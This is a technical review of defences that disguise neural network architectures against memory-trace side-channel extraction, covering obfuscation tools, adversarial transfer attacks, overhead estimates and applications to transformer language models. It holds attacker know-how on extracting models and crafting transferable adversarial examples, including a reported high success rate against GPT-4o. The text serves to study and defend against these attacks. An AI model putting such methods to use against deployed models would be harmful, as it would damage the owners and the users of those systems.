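Recovering the wrong architecture doesn't necessarily harm the attacker. The true architecture matters only to a competitor who wants the design itself. Someone who wants a cheap copy of an image classifier needs a network that classifies images well, even if its layers differ from the original's, and someone who wants to fool the original needs a substitute model that reacts to images in a similar way.

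Li and colleagues introduced NeurObfuscator in 2021 but left for later work the tests of how accurate a network with the extracted architecture would be after training and how useful it would be for crafting misleading inputs. Papers from 2022 and 2023 ran both tests, with conflicting results.

### Wrong architectures that train well

Zhou and colleagues developed ObfuNAS in 2022 because a disguised architecture can be more accurate than the one it hides. In their most extreme example, the original classifies 77.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and an attacker who trains the disguised architecture gets 93.02%. The defender sets the weights of the added parts so that they have no effect. The attacker doesn't recover any weights and has to train the whole network, so the added parts can learn something useful.

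A CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 77.2% has little value to an attacker, though. For their main tests, Zhou and colleagues chose original networks with a good trade-off between accuracy and the amount of arithmetic required. They also assumed a strong attacker, who recovers the altered architecture perfectly and can train it as well as the developer could, on similar data. Their results therefore don't count an extraction model's mistakes in the defender's favor.

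ObfuNAS looks for the equivalent network that would be least accurate after retraining:

π* = the π in Ω with the lowest accuracy, subject to FLOPs(π) < τ,

where Ω is the set of architectures that the permitted changes can produce, FLOPs(π) is the amount of arithmetic that π needs and τ is the limit on it. The tool looks for π* with an evolutionary search similar to NeurObfuscator's.

Training every candidate would take too long, so Zhou and colleagues used three existing collections of networks. NAS-Bench-101 is a table of results for 423,000 architectures already trained on CIFAR-10. NAS-Bench-301 covers about 10¹⁸ architectures and predicts their accuracy with a trained model. AlphaNet is a large ImageNet network that contains many smaller ones, which share its weights.

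The tool has seven kinds of change. Widening, deepening, filter padding and zero-output layers work much as they do in NeurObfuscator. The other three are meant to make the copy harder to train:

- A convolution replaces an average-pooling layer. Averaging a 3 × 3 patch is the same as applying a filter with nine weights of 1/9 to one channel and zeros to the others.
- An identity convolution replaces a shortcut.
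- A new shortcut connects two layers, and the defender multiplies what it carries by zero.

The new shortcut interferes with the attacker's training. Suppose two convolutions, A and B, both read x, and the network adds their results: y = A * x + B * x. A shortcut from the output of A to the input of B changes this to

y = A * x + B * (x + A * x).

The defender uses a zero to cancel the added term. An attacker who doesn't know about the zero trains with the term in place, so every adjustment to A changes B's input.

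The table shows results for seven of the fifteen originals. The percentages in brackets are the extra arithmetic compared with the original.

| Original network | Accuracy | Copy of the ObfuNAS version | Copy of the NeurObfuscator version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101, small | 84.61% | 82.65% (+0%) | 87.11% (+437%) |
| NAS-Bench-101, medium | 89.63% | 87.02% (+14%) | 91.73% (+326%) |
| NAS-Bench-101, large | 93.67% | 92.94% (+0%) | 93.53% (+19%) |
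| NAS-Bench-301, first | 92.86% | 91.74% (+50%) | 92.87% (+3%) |
| NAS-Bench-301, second | 93.81% | 92.46% (+47%) | 93.76% (+6%) |
| AlphaNet, smallest | 77.78% | 77.41% (+31%) | 77.96% (+68%) |
| AlphaNet, largest | 80.82% | 80.85% (+12%) | 81.23% (+39%) |

ObfuNAS lowered the attacker's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points on the two CIFAR-10 collections and by almost nothing on AlphaNet, where it could only enlarge the networks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlphaNet's shortcuts make bigger networks easy to train. NeurObfuscator's changes mostly left the attacker with an equal or better classifier. The comparison on the small and medium networks is uneven, because NeurObfuscator's versions were several times larger and larger networks are usually more accurate.

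When each kind of change was tested alone, the new kinds worked better. On the medium network, adding connections reduced the copy's accuracy to 88.18% with no extra arithmetic, while enlarging the layers reduced it to 88.25% with 14% more arithmetic. On NAS-Bench-301, replacing pooling layers and shortcuts with convolutions caused nearly all of the accuracy loss.

The added shortcuts have more overhead than the zeros in the table indicate, because Zhou and colleagues counted arithmetic but not memory traffic. A shortcut appears in a memory trace only if the chip fetches the earlier feature map. An optimizing compiler might also detect the multiplication by zero and remove the connection, which would remove the protection too.

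Zhou and colleagues argue that even a 1% loss matters to people who search for architectures, and that losses of this size make extraction "meaningless". For an attacker who just wants a working classifier, 87% accuracy instead of nearly 90% is a modest loss. The attacker could also reduce the loss by removing a suspicious shortcut and retraining, although the threat model assumes they train exactly what the trace shows. If the extracted network had eight suspicious shortcuts, testing each removal separately would take eight more training runs.

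### Copies that failed to train

Three other experiments seem to show that obfuscation ruins the attacker's copy. Che and Wang retrained AlexNet with the extra layers that an observer of DNNCloak would see, using CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. The second column is calculated from AlexNet's eight layers.

| Average sublayers per layer | Layers in the copy | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
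| No division | 8 | 57.30% |
| 8 | about 64 | 43.56% |
| 16 | about 128 | 11.56% |
| 32 | about 256 | 0.91% |

Random guessing would give 1%, so the deepest copy had learned nothing useful. The training signal more likely failed to reach the early layers than the network overfitted, as Che and Wang claim. An overfitted network memorizes its training images and does worse on new ones, but it normally still does much better than guessing. Training adjusts a network from its last layer backwards, and each layer weakens or amplifies the signal it passes on. If each layer passed on 90%, then 43% of the signal would get through 8 layers, 0.1% through 64, and about two parts in a trillion through 256.

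Designers solved the problem of training very deep networks years ago with shortcut connections and batch normalization. Che and Wang used "the same training settings" for every version and don't report trying either remedy. Their table therefore shows the results an attacker would get by training a 256-layer network as if it had eight layers.

To test NeuroUnlock, Ahmadi and colleagues trained versions of VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes through the data, all with the same optimizer and learning rate. The original architecture reached 70% accuracy, and the one NeuroUnlock recovered came within 1.4% of that. The version altered with NeurObfuscator stayed near 10%, no better than guessing. The version altered with ReDLock trained, but more slowly.

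The training recipe is a likelier cause of these results than depth alone. ReDLock generally adds more layers than NeurObfuscator, yet its version learned and NeurObfuscator's didn't. Even the original network did poorly with this recipe, while two other networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 in *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reached 91.76% and 93.61%. A network without shortcuts can easily get stuck at chance accuracy if the learning rate is too high, and a lower rate often fixes this.

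Missing normalization may also have contributed. NeurObfuscator's imitation attackers have no label for batch normalization, so an attacker who copied their output literally would leave it out, which hurts a deep network more than a shallow one. But the attacker can add a normalization step after each convolution, as many designers do. The networks in NAS-Bench-101 have one after every convolution and were trained for up to 108 epochs, which may be why the altered architectures in the ObfuNAS tests did so well.

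In the DNN-Alias experiments, the copy failed because the LSTM attack misread the trace. Ahmadi and colleagues found that the altered VGG-11 trained about as well as the original, but the architecture the attack extracted from its trace didn't train properly, with a 75% drop in accuracy. An attacker with a better extraction model would have had a trainable network. After NeuroUnlock, the copy's accuracy was 10% lower than the original's, and it took about eight more passes to reach that level.

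None of these papers varied the depth, the normalization and the learning rate separately, so the failures are weak evidence that obfuscation protects against copying. An attacker whose copy is stuck at 10% can also see that something is wrong, and has every reason to change the recipe or the architecture and try again. The smaller losses that ObfuNAS causes are harder to notice.

### Does a copy need the original's architecture?

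An attacker who can query the original can train any network to imitate it. The copy can be judged by its accuracy, which is the share of images it classifies correctly, or by its fidelity, which is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. If both networks are right on 90% of images, they could agree on anything from 80% (if they never fail on the same image) to 100%.

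Oliynyk and colleagues tested 180 ways of training a copy of each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers. They varied the copy's architecture, the images, the number of queries (up to 45,000) and how the attacker chose them. The attacker saw only the class that the original assigned to each image. They concluded that knowing the original's architecture isn't crucial, and that the attacker should choose a network suited to the images available for training. In a test in *DeepTracer* (2025), a paper on tracing stolen models, a copy with the same architecture as the original reached 83.49% on CIFAR-10. Copies with other architectures reached between 81.16% and 83.30%, at most 2.3 percentage points lower.

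*MISLEADER* (2025), which describes a defence against copying a model by querying it, reports a much larger effect. Its attacker had no real images and sent artificial ones to the original model. In tests with ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121, copies were much more accurate when the two architectures matched. Hiding the architecture may therefore matter more when the attacker has no suitable data. The experiments on obfuscation all describe attackers who have data, because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are public.

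*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) found that a copy with high overall agreement can still disagree with the original on particular inputs. The attacker in that study already used a well-matched architecture, and according to the paper, a mismatch should make the disagreement worse. The disagreement matters most to an attacker who wants to cause an error in the original on a specific image.

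### Crafting misleading inputs

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give the wrong answer. An attacker normally needs the network's weights to calculate the change. An attacker without them can train a substitute network, craft the examples on that, and hope that they also fool the original (a transfer attack). An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one.

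The best evidence that architecture matters comes from the 2019 tests of DeepSniffer. Hu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ResNet-18 with 1,000 ImageNet images from ten classes. For each attack, they crafted the adversarial examples on several substitute models at once.

| Substitutes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Mixture of four other designs | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
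| Other members of the ResNet family | 43% |
| Extracted architectures | 75.9% |

An attacker who knew only that the original was some kind of ResNet would have reached 43%, and the extracted details raised that to 75.9%. Obfuscation that hid the details but not the family would have prevented only part of the gain.

Ahmadi and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on VGG-11. The figures for DNN-Alias come from their 2023 paper and the rest from the NeuroUnlock paper.

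| Architecture of the substitute | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original VGG-11 | 98% |
| Altered with NeurObfuscator | 0.3% |
| Altered with ReDLock | 0.3% |
| Altered with DNN-Alias | 0.2% |
| NeurObfuscator, after NeuroUnlock | 75% |
| DNN-Alias, after NeuroUnlock | 51% |
| ReDLock, after NeuroUnlock | 40% |
| Public GoogleNet | 14% |
| Public Inception-V3 | 48% |
| Public ResNet-34 | 88% |

For NeurObfuscator, the fall from 98% to 0.3% is less decisive than it looks, because it probably has the same cause as the failed training. A substitute that has learned nothing can't show which changes to an image matter, so the attacker adds little more than random noise. This doesn't explain the 0.3% for ReDLock, where the substitute did train.

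The 88% for ResNet-34 is a bigger problem for the defence. This attacker extracted nothing from the trace and still did better than one who used NeuroUnlock on any of the three defences. Hiding the architecture perfectly would have reduced the success rate only from 98% to 88%. Ahmadi and colleagues reply that the attacker doesn't know which family of networks to choose. But their threat model lets the attacker submit inputs and see the answers. With 100 trial images from each public network, or 300 queries in all, the attacker could easily tell an 88% success rate from 48% or 14%. Even choosing one of the three at random would average 50%, about what NeuroUnlock achieves against DNN-Alias.

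The attacker could also combine several substitutes. The NeuroUnlock paper describes using the three public networks together with the extracted one. If the reported 0.3% came from such a combination, the attacker would have done far better without the extracted network.

Part of the contrast with the DeepSniffer results comes from the type of attack, since causing any error is easier than causing a chosen one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that untargeted tests can overstate how well attacks transfer. A common setting lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which may damage the image enough to confuse any network. The paper recommends a limit of 4. Ahmadi and colleagues don't state their limit, so both the 88% and the 98% may be inflated.

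Wang and colleagues also found that architecture does not reliably predict transfer. Attacks transferred poorly between two networks with the same architecture if only one had been hardened against adversarial examples, while hardened networks with different architectures could share weaknesses. A test in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) suggests that the choice among convolutional networks matters less than combining broadly different types of network. Obfuscation usually turns one convolutional network into another, so it hides the less important fact of which convolutional network is in use.

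Attackers with enough substitute models may not need the architecture. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that transfer improves steadily as the number of substitutes grows. They reached a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4o, whose architecture OpenAI had not published.

Neither of two newer experiments on transformers isolates the effect of architecture, though both appear to suggest that secrecy helps. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) attacked OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot, with visual patterns crafted on other models. The robot completed 33–41% of its tasks when the patterns came from the model OpenVLA's developers started from, and 44–45% when they came from a more distant relative. But the closer model also shares OpenVLA's training history, which could explain the difference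 just as well.

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) inferred the numbers of layers and attention heads from a GPU's power consumption and temperature. Attacks crafted on substitute models with those numbers fooled two image transformers 94% of the time on average. They did not test a substitute of the wrong size, so it is unknown how much the leaked numbers helped. In a separate test, they built copies of a translation model without knowing the width of its feed-forward layers. Copies with widths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 scored 93.5, 93.08 and 93.53 for similarity to the target. At least for that model, an attacker misled about the width by a factor of four would have lost very little.

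### When the design itself is the secret

The case for obfuscation is stronger if the owner has invented a new architecture. Zhou and colleagues point out that finding a good one can be extremely expensive, with about 10¹⁸ candidates in one widely used search space. A competitor who extracts the architecture avoids that expense. For a published design such as VGG-11 or ResNet-18, the only secret is which one the owner used.

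If the architecture is a trade secret, the defense should also be judged by how efficient the attacker's copy is. Judged by accuracy alone, NeurObfuscator failed on the small network from NAS-Bench-101, because the copy scored 87.11% and the original 84.61%. But the copy needs 203 million operations per image, compared with 38 million for the original. Even the medium network in the same collection is more accurate than the copy (89.63%) and needs fewer operations (129 million). The attacker has a usable classifier but hasn't learned the efficient design that made the original valuable, which could be a serious loss if the classifier has to run on a phone or a camera.

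The protection lasts only until the competitor works out which parts are unnecessary. They could remove one layer at a time, retrain, and keep each change that doesn't reduce accuracy, which is a much smaller search than starting from nothing. A partial extraction may also be enough if the valuable idea is a new type of block that appears many times in the network. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes architecture obfuscation as particularly effective for proprietary designs. But the experiments described here used published networks or entries from public collections, and none measured how much work a competitor would need to turn the disguised design into one as efficient as the original.

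## What does the protection cost, on small networks and on large language models?

Published results for these defences range from a protected network that runs faster than the unprotected version to one that takes twice as long. The results vary partly because the designs differ and partly because researchers measured them differently. Some timed a real GPU and others simulated a memory chip, and some gave the protected network optimizations that the unprotected one didn't have. The table gives each defence's overhead relative to an unprotected network.

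| Defence | Test platform | What the researchers counted | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator, 2021 paper | Nvidia GPU | Running time | 1.02 (chosen budget) |
| NeurObfuscator, 2022 rerun | Nvidia GPU | Clock cycles | 1.37 |
| ReDLock | Nvidia GPU | Clock cycles | 2 |
| DNN-Alias | Nvidia GPU | Time to read, write and compute | 1.13, 1.40 and 0.75 |
| Shuffled windows (Liu and colleagues) | Simulated traces | Memory accesses | 1.045–1.39 |
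| DNNCloak | Memory simulator | Memory cycles | 0.86 |
| NeuroPlug | Accelerator and memory simulators | Total cycles | Slightly above 1 |

### Slowdowns on real GPUs

The 2% for NeurObfuscator is the budget Li and colleagues set for their search, not a fixed property of the method. When Ahmadi and colleagues ran the tool for *NeuroUnlock*, four small image classifiers needed an average of 1.37 times as many clock cycles. They don't state their budget, so the tool may have stayed within it. The architectures their attack recovered needed only 1.06 times the original cycles. A successful attacker therefore avoids most of the slowdown, which still affects the owner's network on every run.

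ReDLock doubled the number of cycles, which is close to the increase expected from the 2021 timings of single convolutions. The midpoints of the ranges measured there are about 34% extra time for a split, 64% for deepening and 100% for a zero-output layer. ReDLock makes each change with a probability of one half, so the expected addition is half of 198%, or 99%. Ahmadi and colleagues consider the doubling acceptable, but that depends on the device. For example, a camera that needs 20 milliseconds per image can keep up with 30 images a second, but if that time doubles to 40 milliseconds, it can process only 25.

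How much DNN-Alias slows a network depends on how much the GPU can do at once. Ahmadi and colleagues found that, on average, reading from memory took 13% longer and writing 40% longer, while computing took 25% less time. Suppose the original network spends one millisecond on each. If the GPU does them one after another, the total rises from 3 to 3.28 milliseconds (9%). If it does all three at the same time, the total is the time taken by the slowest, which rises from 1 to 1.4 milliseconds. The paper's comparison with other defences gives a latency of about 1.4 times the original, which fits the second case. That 40% increase is also midway between the two budgets they tested, 20% and 60%.

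The drop in computing time is odd, because none of the changes removes any arithmetic. The GPU may process the smaller pieces of a split layer more efficiently. Or the figures may be averages per kernel, in which case the total time could still have risen. For example, if 28 kernels replaced 20 and each took 25% less time, the total would rise by 5%.

### Savings from pruning and compression

Networks protected with DNNCloak use 0.86 times the memory cycles of the unprotected baseline, because an accompanying optimization removes more cycles than the defence adds.

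Che and Wang report that dividing the layers and keeping some of the data on the chip raised the memory cycles to between 1.06 and 1.28 times the baseline, depending on the network. With the dummy accesses during pooling, the average was 1.26. They then pruned the networks by setting the smallest 40% of the weights to zero and not storing them. This brought the average down to 0.86 times the baseline, with an accuracy loss of less than 0.1%.

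The owner of an unprotected network can prune it too. Pruning multiplied DNNCloak's cycles by 0.86 / 1.26 = 0.68. If it reduced the unprotected network's cycles by the same factor, DNNCloak would still add 26%. Results also varied widely around the average. DNNCloak with pruning took 0.73 times the baseline cycles on VGG-16 and 0.69 times on VGG-19, but 1.02 times on AlexNet and 1.08 times on LeNet, a small digit classifier.

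The saving also depends on an unusual storage format. The simulation stores each weight in eight bytes, so a filter of width 3 takes up 72 bytes. The memory delivers data in 64-byte blocks, so an unpruned filter needs two blocks, while a pruned one fits into one. Many accelerators store a weight in one byte, so the whole filter would take up only nine. Pruning would then save three or four bytes per filter, but DNNCloak's record of where each weight belongs would add four to six.

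How much the extra memory cycles slow a network depends on the chip. Suppose a chip needs 10 milliseconds for arithmetic and 7 milliseconds for memory traffic, and does both at once. With 26% more memory time, the traffic takes 8.8 milliseconds, still less than the arithmetic, so the network runs no slower. On a chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory, the network would take almost 26% longer to run.

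NeuroPlug's reported 15% advantage over DNNCloak has a similar explanation. In Shrivastava and Sarangi's simulations, a chip that compressed its data without protecting it was 2.52 times as fast as the baseline. They describe NeuroPlug as slightly slower than the baseline, so its fixed-size bins, gaps and dummy data use up all the time that compression saves. NeuroPlug takes roughly two and a half times as long as the chip that only compresses.

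NeuroPlug compresses both weights and feature maps, while DNNCloak compresses only the weights. Shrivastava and Sarangi don't test DNNCloak with compressed feature maps, so the 15% difference doesn't establish which way of hiding the architecture adds less overhead. Che and Wang found that DNNCloak was faster than an unprotected chip, but in Shrivastava and Sarangi's later simulations it was slower than NeuroPlug, and therefore slower than the unprotected baseline.

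### Setting up the defence

Some of the overhead comes before the protected network runs. For every new kind of GPU, a defender who uses NeurObfuscator has to record traces from thousands of random networks (5,000 in the 2022 rerun) and train predictors on them. ReDLock needs the predictors too, but it tries only 20 versions of each network, while NeurObfuscator's search tries about 320.

DNN-Alias needs no predictors. Ahmadi and colleagues describe it as independent of the hardware, but a network with well-balanced layers on one GPU may be less balanced on another, so the defender may have to repeat the search for each device. Suppose a company ships five networks on four kinds of device. NeurObfuscator would require it to record 20,000 random networks, train four sets of predictors and run 20 searches with 6,400 trials in total. DNN-Alias would require only the 6,400 trials.

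A busy server soon makes up for these one-time costs. If a network runs a million times a day, a 2% slowdown adds as much time as 20,000 runs. The function-preserving changes work with any weights, so the owner can retrain the network without repeating the search as long as the architecture stays the same.

DNNCloak and NeuroPlug need new chips instead. NeuroPlug's added circuits take up 1.58 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre design, about half of it for buffers, and consume 130 milliwatts. They increase the area of the original 5.5-square-millimetre accelerator by 29%, though Shrivastava and Sarangi call the overhead modest.

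### The same changes in a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of d numbers. The model consists of a stack of nearly identical blocks. In each block, attention combines the current token with data stored from earlier ones, and a feed-forward layer then processes every token separately. In many current models, the feed-forward layer computes

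y = D(φ(Gx) ⊙ Ux),

where x is the token's list and φ the activation function. G and U are weight matrices that each turn the d numbers into f numbers, ⊙ multiplies the two results position by position, and D turns the product back into d numbers. The block then adds y to x through a shortcut.

Three of the changes developed for convolutional networks carry over:

- **Splitting:** the defender divides the f positions into two groups and computes y = D₁(φ(G₁x) ⊙ U₁x) + D₂(φ(G₂x) ⊙ U₂x). This works with any activation function, because φ treats each position separately.
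- **Widening:** the defender adds rows to G and U, which can contain any numbers, and matching columns of zeros to D.
- **Zero-output block:** the defender inserts a whole new block and sets D and the last matrix of its attention part to zero. The block then computes x + 0 + 0 = x.

Zero-output blocks suit transformers better than they suit most convolutional networks. Every real transformer block already has shortcuts, and a dummy block can have exactly the same dimensions as its neighbours, so an attacker cannot identify it by its shape or position.

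The model's main width, d, is harder to disguise. Transformers repeatedly rescale the whole list of d numbers, often by dividing each one by the square root of the average of their squares. Adding zeros to the list lowers that average. If d grows from 4,096 to 5,120, the average falls to 80% of its former value and the rescaled numbers become about 12% too large. The defender has to correct this in the weights that follow and enlarge nearly every matrix in the model.

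The extra memory traffic is easy to estimate because the chip must read every weight in the blocks to generate one token for a single user. These figures are an original calculation, not a published measurement. They assume 32 blocks, d = 4,096, f = 14,336 and two bytes per weight, about the size of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Each feed-forward layer has 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 = 176.2 million weights. Attention adds 41.9 million per block, in two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and two of 4,096 × 1,024. In total, the blocks have 6.98 billion weights, so the chip reads 13.96 gigabytes for each token.

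| Change | Extra weights | Extra traffic per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting every feed-forward layer in two | None | 1.3 megabytes | 0.01% |
| Widening every feed-forward layer by a quarter | 1.41 billion | 2.82 gigabytes | 20% |
| Adding one zero-output block | 218 million | 0.44 gigabytes | 3% |
| Adding eight zero-output blocks | 1.74 billion | 3.49 gigabytes | 25% |

The 1.3 megabytes for splitting come from reading x twice and adding the partial results, and this traffic may never leave the chip's cache. Splitting is likely to slow the model mainly because the GPU has to start more programs. *CloakLM* points out that memory bandwidth limits the speed of language models, so for the other changes the running time should rise roughly in line with the traffic. On a chip that reads 1,000 gigabytes per second, widening would raise the time per token from about 14.0 to 16.8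 milliseconds. It would also take up 2.82 gigabytes of the GPU's memory.

A dummy block has to read more memory as a conversation gets longer. Its attention part must store data for every earlier token and read them back, as the real blocks do, or its trace would look different from theirs. With the dimensions above, that is 4,096 bytes per earlier token. After 32,000 tokens, the dummy block would read another 131 megabytes for each new token, 30% more than reading its weights alone.

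### How large models change the trace

VGG-16's first layer has 1,728 weights and produces 3.2 million values. In the language model above, the matrix G has 58.7 million weights but produces only 14,336 values per token, which take up 28 kilobytes and fit in a cache. While the model generates text for one user, the memory trace therefore consists almost entirely of weight reads, and few of the read-after-write dependencies that mark layer boundaries reach the memory bus. These dependencies reappear in the trace when the model processes a long prompt, because it handles many tokens together. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, G produces 58.7 million values, as many as it has weights.

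The weight reads alone can still reveal the architecture if the attacker can tell where each matrix begins and ends. If a square attention matrix has 16.8 million weights, d is the square root of that number, 4,096. Dividing the 58.7 million weights of G by 4,096 gives f = 14,336. If f were widened by a quarter, the same calculation would give 17,920, which is plausible enough not to make the attacker suspicious.

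Fused attention removes another clue. Attention compares each token in the prompt with the others, in several parallel units called heads. With 4,096 tokens and 32 heads, an unfused program produces a table of 4,096 × 4,096 × 32 = 537 million scores, or about 1.07 gigabytes. It writes the table to memory and reads it back, so an attacker can use the table's size to infer the number of heads. A fused program works through the table in small tiles that stay on the chip, so the attacker sees neither the table nor the separate steps that produced it.

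Servers also batch requests, processing those from many users together. A batch of 64 tokens turns the 28 kilobytes into 1.8 megabytes, and the batch size changes as requests arrive and finish. An attacker who doesn't know the batch size can't calculate a width from the traffic. The weights stay the same size, however, so batching does little to hide them.

Batching reduces the memory traffic that widening adds, to only 44 megabytes per token for a batch of 64, because the chip reads each weight once for the whole batch. But widening still requires about 20% more multiplications for every token. With large batches, arithmetic rather than memory often limits speed, and the slowdown would again approach 20%.

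Large models usually run on several chips. One common method gives each chip a slice of every layer, which is the same operation as splitting. On four chips, each would hold 3,584 of the 14,336 positions in the feed-forward layer. An attacker who watches one chip's memory has to multiply the width they see by the number of chips to find the true width, but that number is small and easy to guess. The chips also combine their partial results after the attention and feed-forward parts of each block. A model with 32 blocks therefore makes 64 exchanges per token, and an attacker who can observe the links between chips could count the blocks from these exchanges. If each chip instead holds eight complete blocks, its memory trace shows the true widths but only a quarter of the depth.

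### Tests on newer models and chips

Published tests of structural obfuscation against memory-trace attacks still appear to cover only convolutional networks. Work on transformers in 2025 and 2026 mostly protects secrets other than network structure or involves side channels other than memory traces.

*CloakLM*, from June 2026, protects the weights by scattering them across the GPU's memory so that an attacker who copies the memory can't put them back together. Without the defence, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. They measured no slowdown once the models were running, in tests on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 3 models with 14 and 30 billion weights, but loading took a little over a second longer per billion weights.

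Rearranging the memory again later takes 1.58 seconds for the Llama model, and *CloakLM* reports stable performance when this happens once every 1,500 steps. That adds an average of about one millisecond per step, or 5% if a step takes 20 milliseconds. By comparison, the paper puts the overhead of confidential computing, which runs the model in a protected part of the hardware, at 10–20%.

Scattering the weights wouldn't hide the architecture from someone who watches the memory traffic. CloakLM moves data in pages of two megabytes, so the matrix G in the example fills 56 pages. The page addresses would look random, but the chip would read the same pages in the same order for every token until the next rearrangement. Scattering wouldn't change the amount of data read either. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, warn that fixed rearrangements of weights or intermediate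 values are fast but break under statistical analysis of many runs once the attacker knows the model.

*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (October 2026) presents VeilNN, a defence for phones and similar devices that comes closest to the methods developed against memory traces. It defends against an attacker who unpacks an app on one phone, extracts the model and uses it to craft adversarial examples that also work on every other phone with the same app. VeilNN gives each user a different version of the network. It inserts, splits and merges layers, and also adds redundant channels and slightly changes the weights.

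In the recommended range of settings, about half of the attacks on other users' copies failed. At the upper end of that range, an attacker with the original model succeeded 80% of the time, and one with a single user's copy succeeded 46% of the time. Because VeilNN changes the weights, it doesn't preserve the network's function exactly, and accuracy on the original task differed by an average of 3.29%. In tests on four networks, including an image transformer, splitting altered the structure most, while changing the weights and inserting layers altered it least. The main experiments measure accuracy and attack success but not running time, and none of them uses a memory trace.

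A defence for Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial accelerator, shows how much computation random choices can add on existing chips. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of each protected layer and picked one at random for every run, to stop attackers from recovering weights through electromagnetic emissions. The Edge TPU can't execute "if" statements, so for convolutions it has to compute all the versions and multiply every result but one by zero.

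Protecting only two layers of EfficientNet, an image classifier, with three versions of each raised its running time from 19.5 to 62.0 milliseconds. On a small digit classifier, the defence multiplied the running time by up to 5.57, the model's size by up to 4.33 and the training time by up to 30. A memory-trace defence that chose between several versions of a layer at run time would have the same problem on this chip, but a network rewritten once in advance would not.

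Attackers have also found other ways to observe large models. Chaudhuri and colleagues attacked transformers by reading the GPU's power consumption and temperature about seven times per second, using a standard Nvidia tool that needs no special privileges. Zero-output blocks would probably mislead an attacker using this method, because the GPU uses power to run them, but rearranging addresses wouldn't. Nvidia advised turning off these readings for sensitive uses, which doesn't slow the model.

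In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from the electromagnetic emissions of the units that do most of the matrix arithmetic on modern GPUs. In an exploratory test with language models, they detected leakage from a metre away through glass. Kurian and colleagues had written that no one had demonstrated side-channel attacks on language models running on local devices. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, published in October 2026, describes such an attack, which recovers the user's prompts and the model's output rather than the model's architecture.

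Dummy layers have a further problem in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative feed-forward layers, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *MoEcho* (2025) describes how an attacker can use an Nvidia A6000 GPU's performance counters and address-translation cache to learn which experts a model uses. A dummy expert that the model never selects would not appear in the memory trace. The defender would have to make the model run it regularly, which would lose some of the speed that this design is meant to provide.

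Obfuscating an open-weight model could at most conceal which published model a company is using, because developers publish the number of blocks and all the widths of models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 together with the weights. *CloakLM* assumes that the attacker already knows these details. Obfuscation could protect more if the developer keeps the architecture secret, but in the example above, disguising the width of the feed-forward layers would add 2.82 gigabytes of memory traffic for every token the model generates for a single user.
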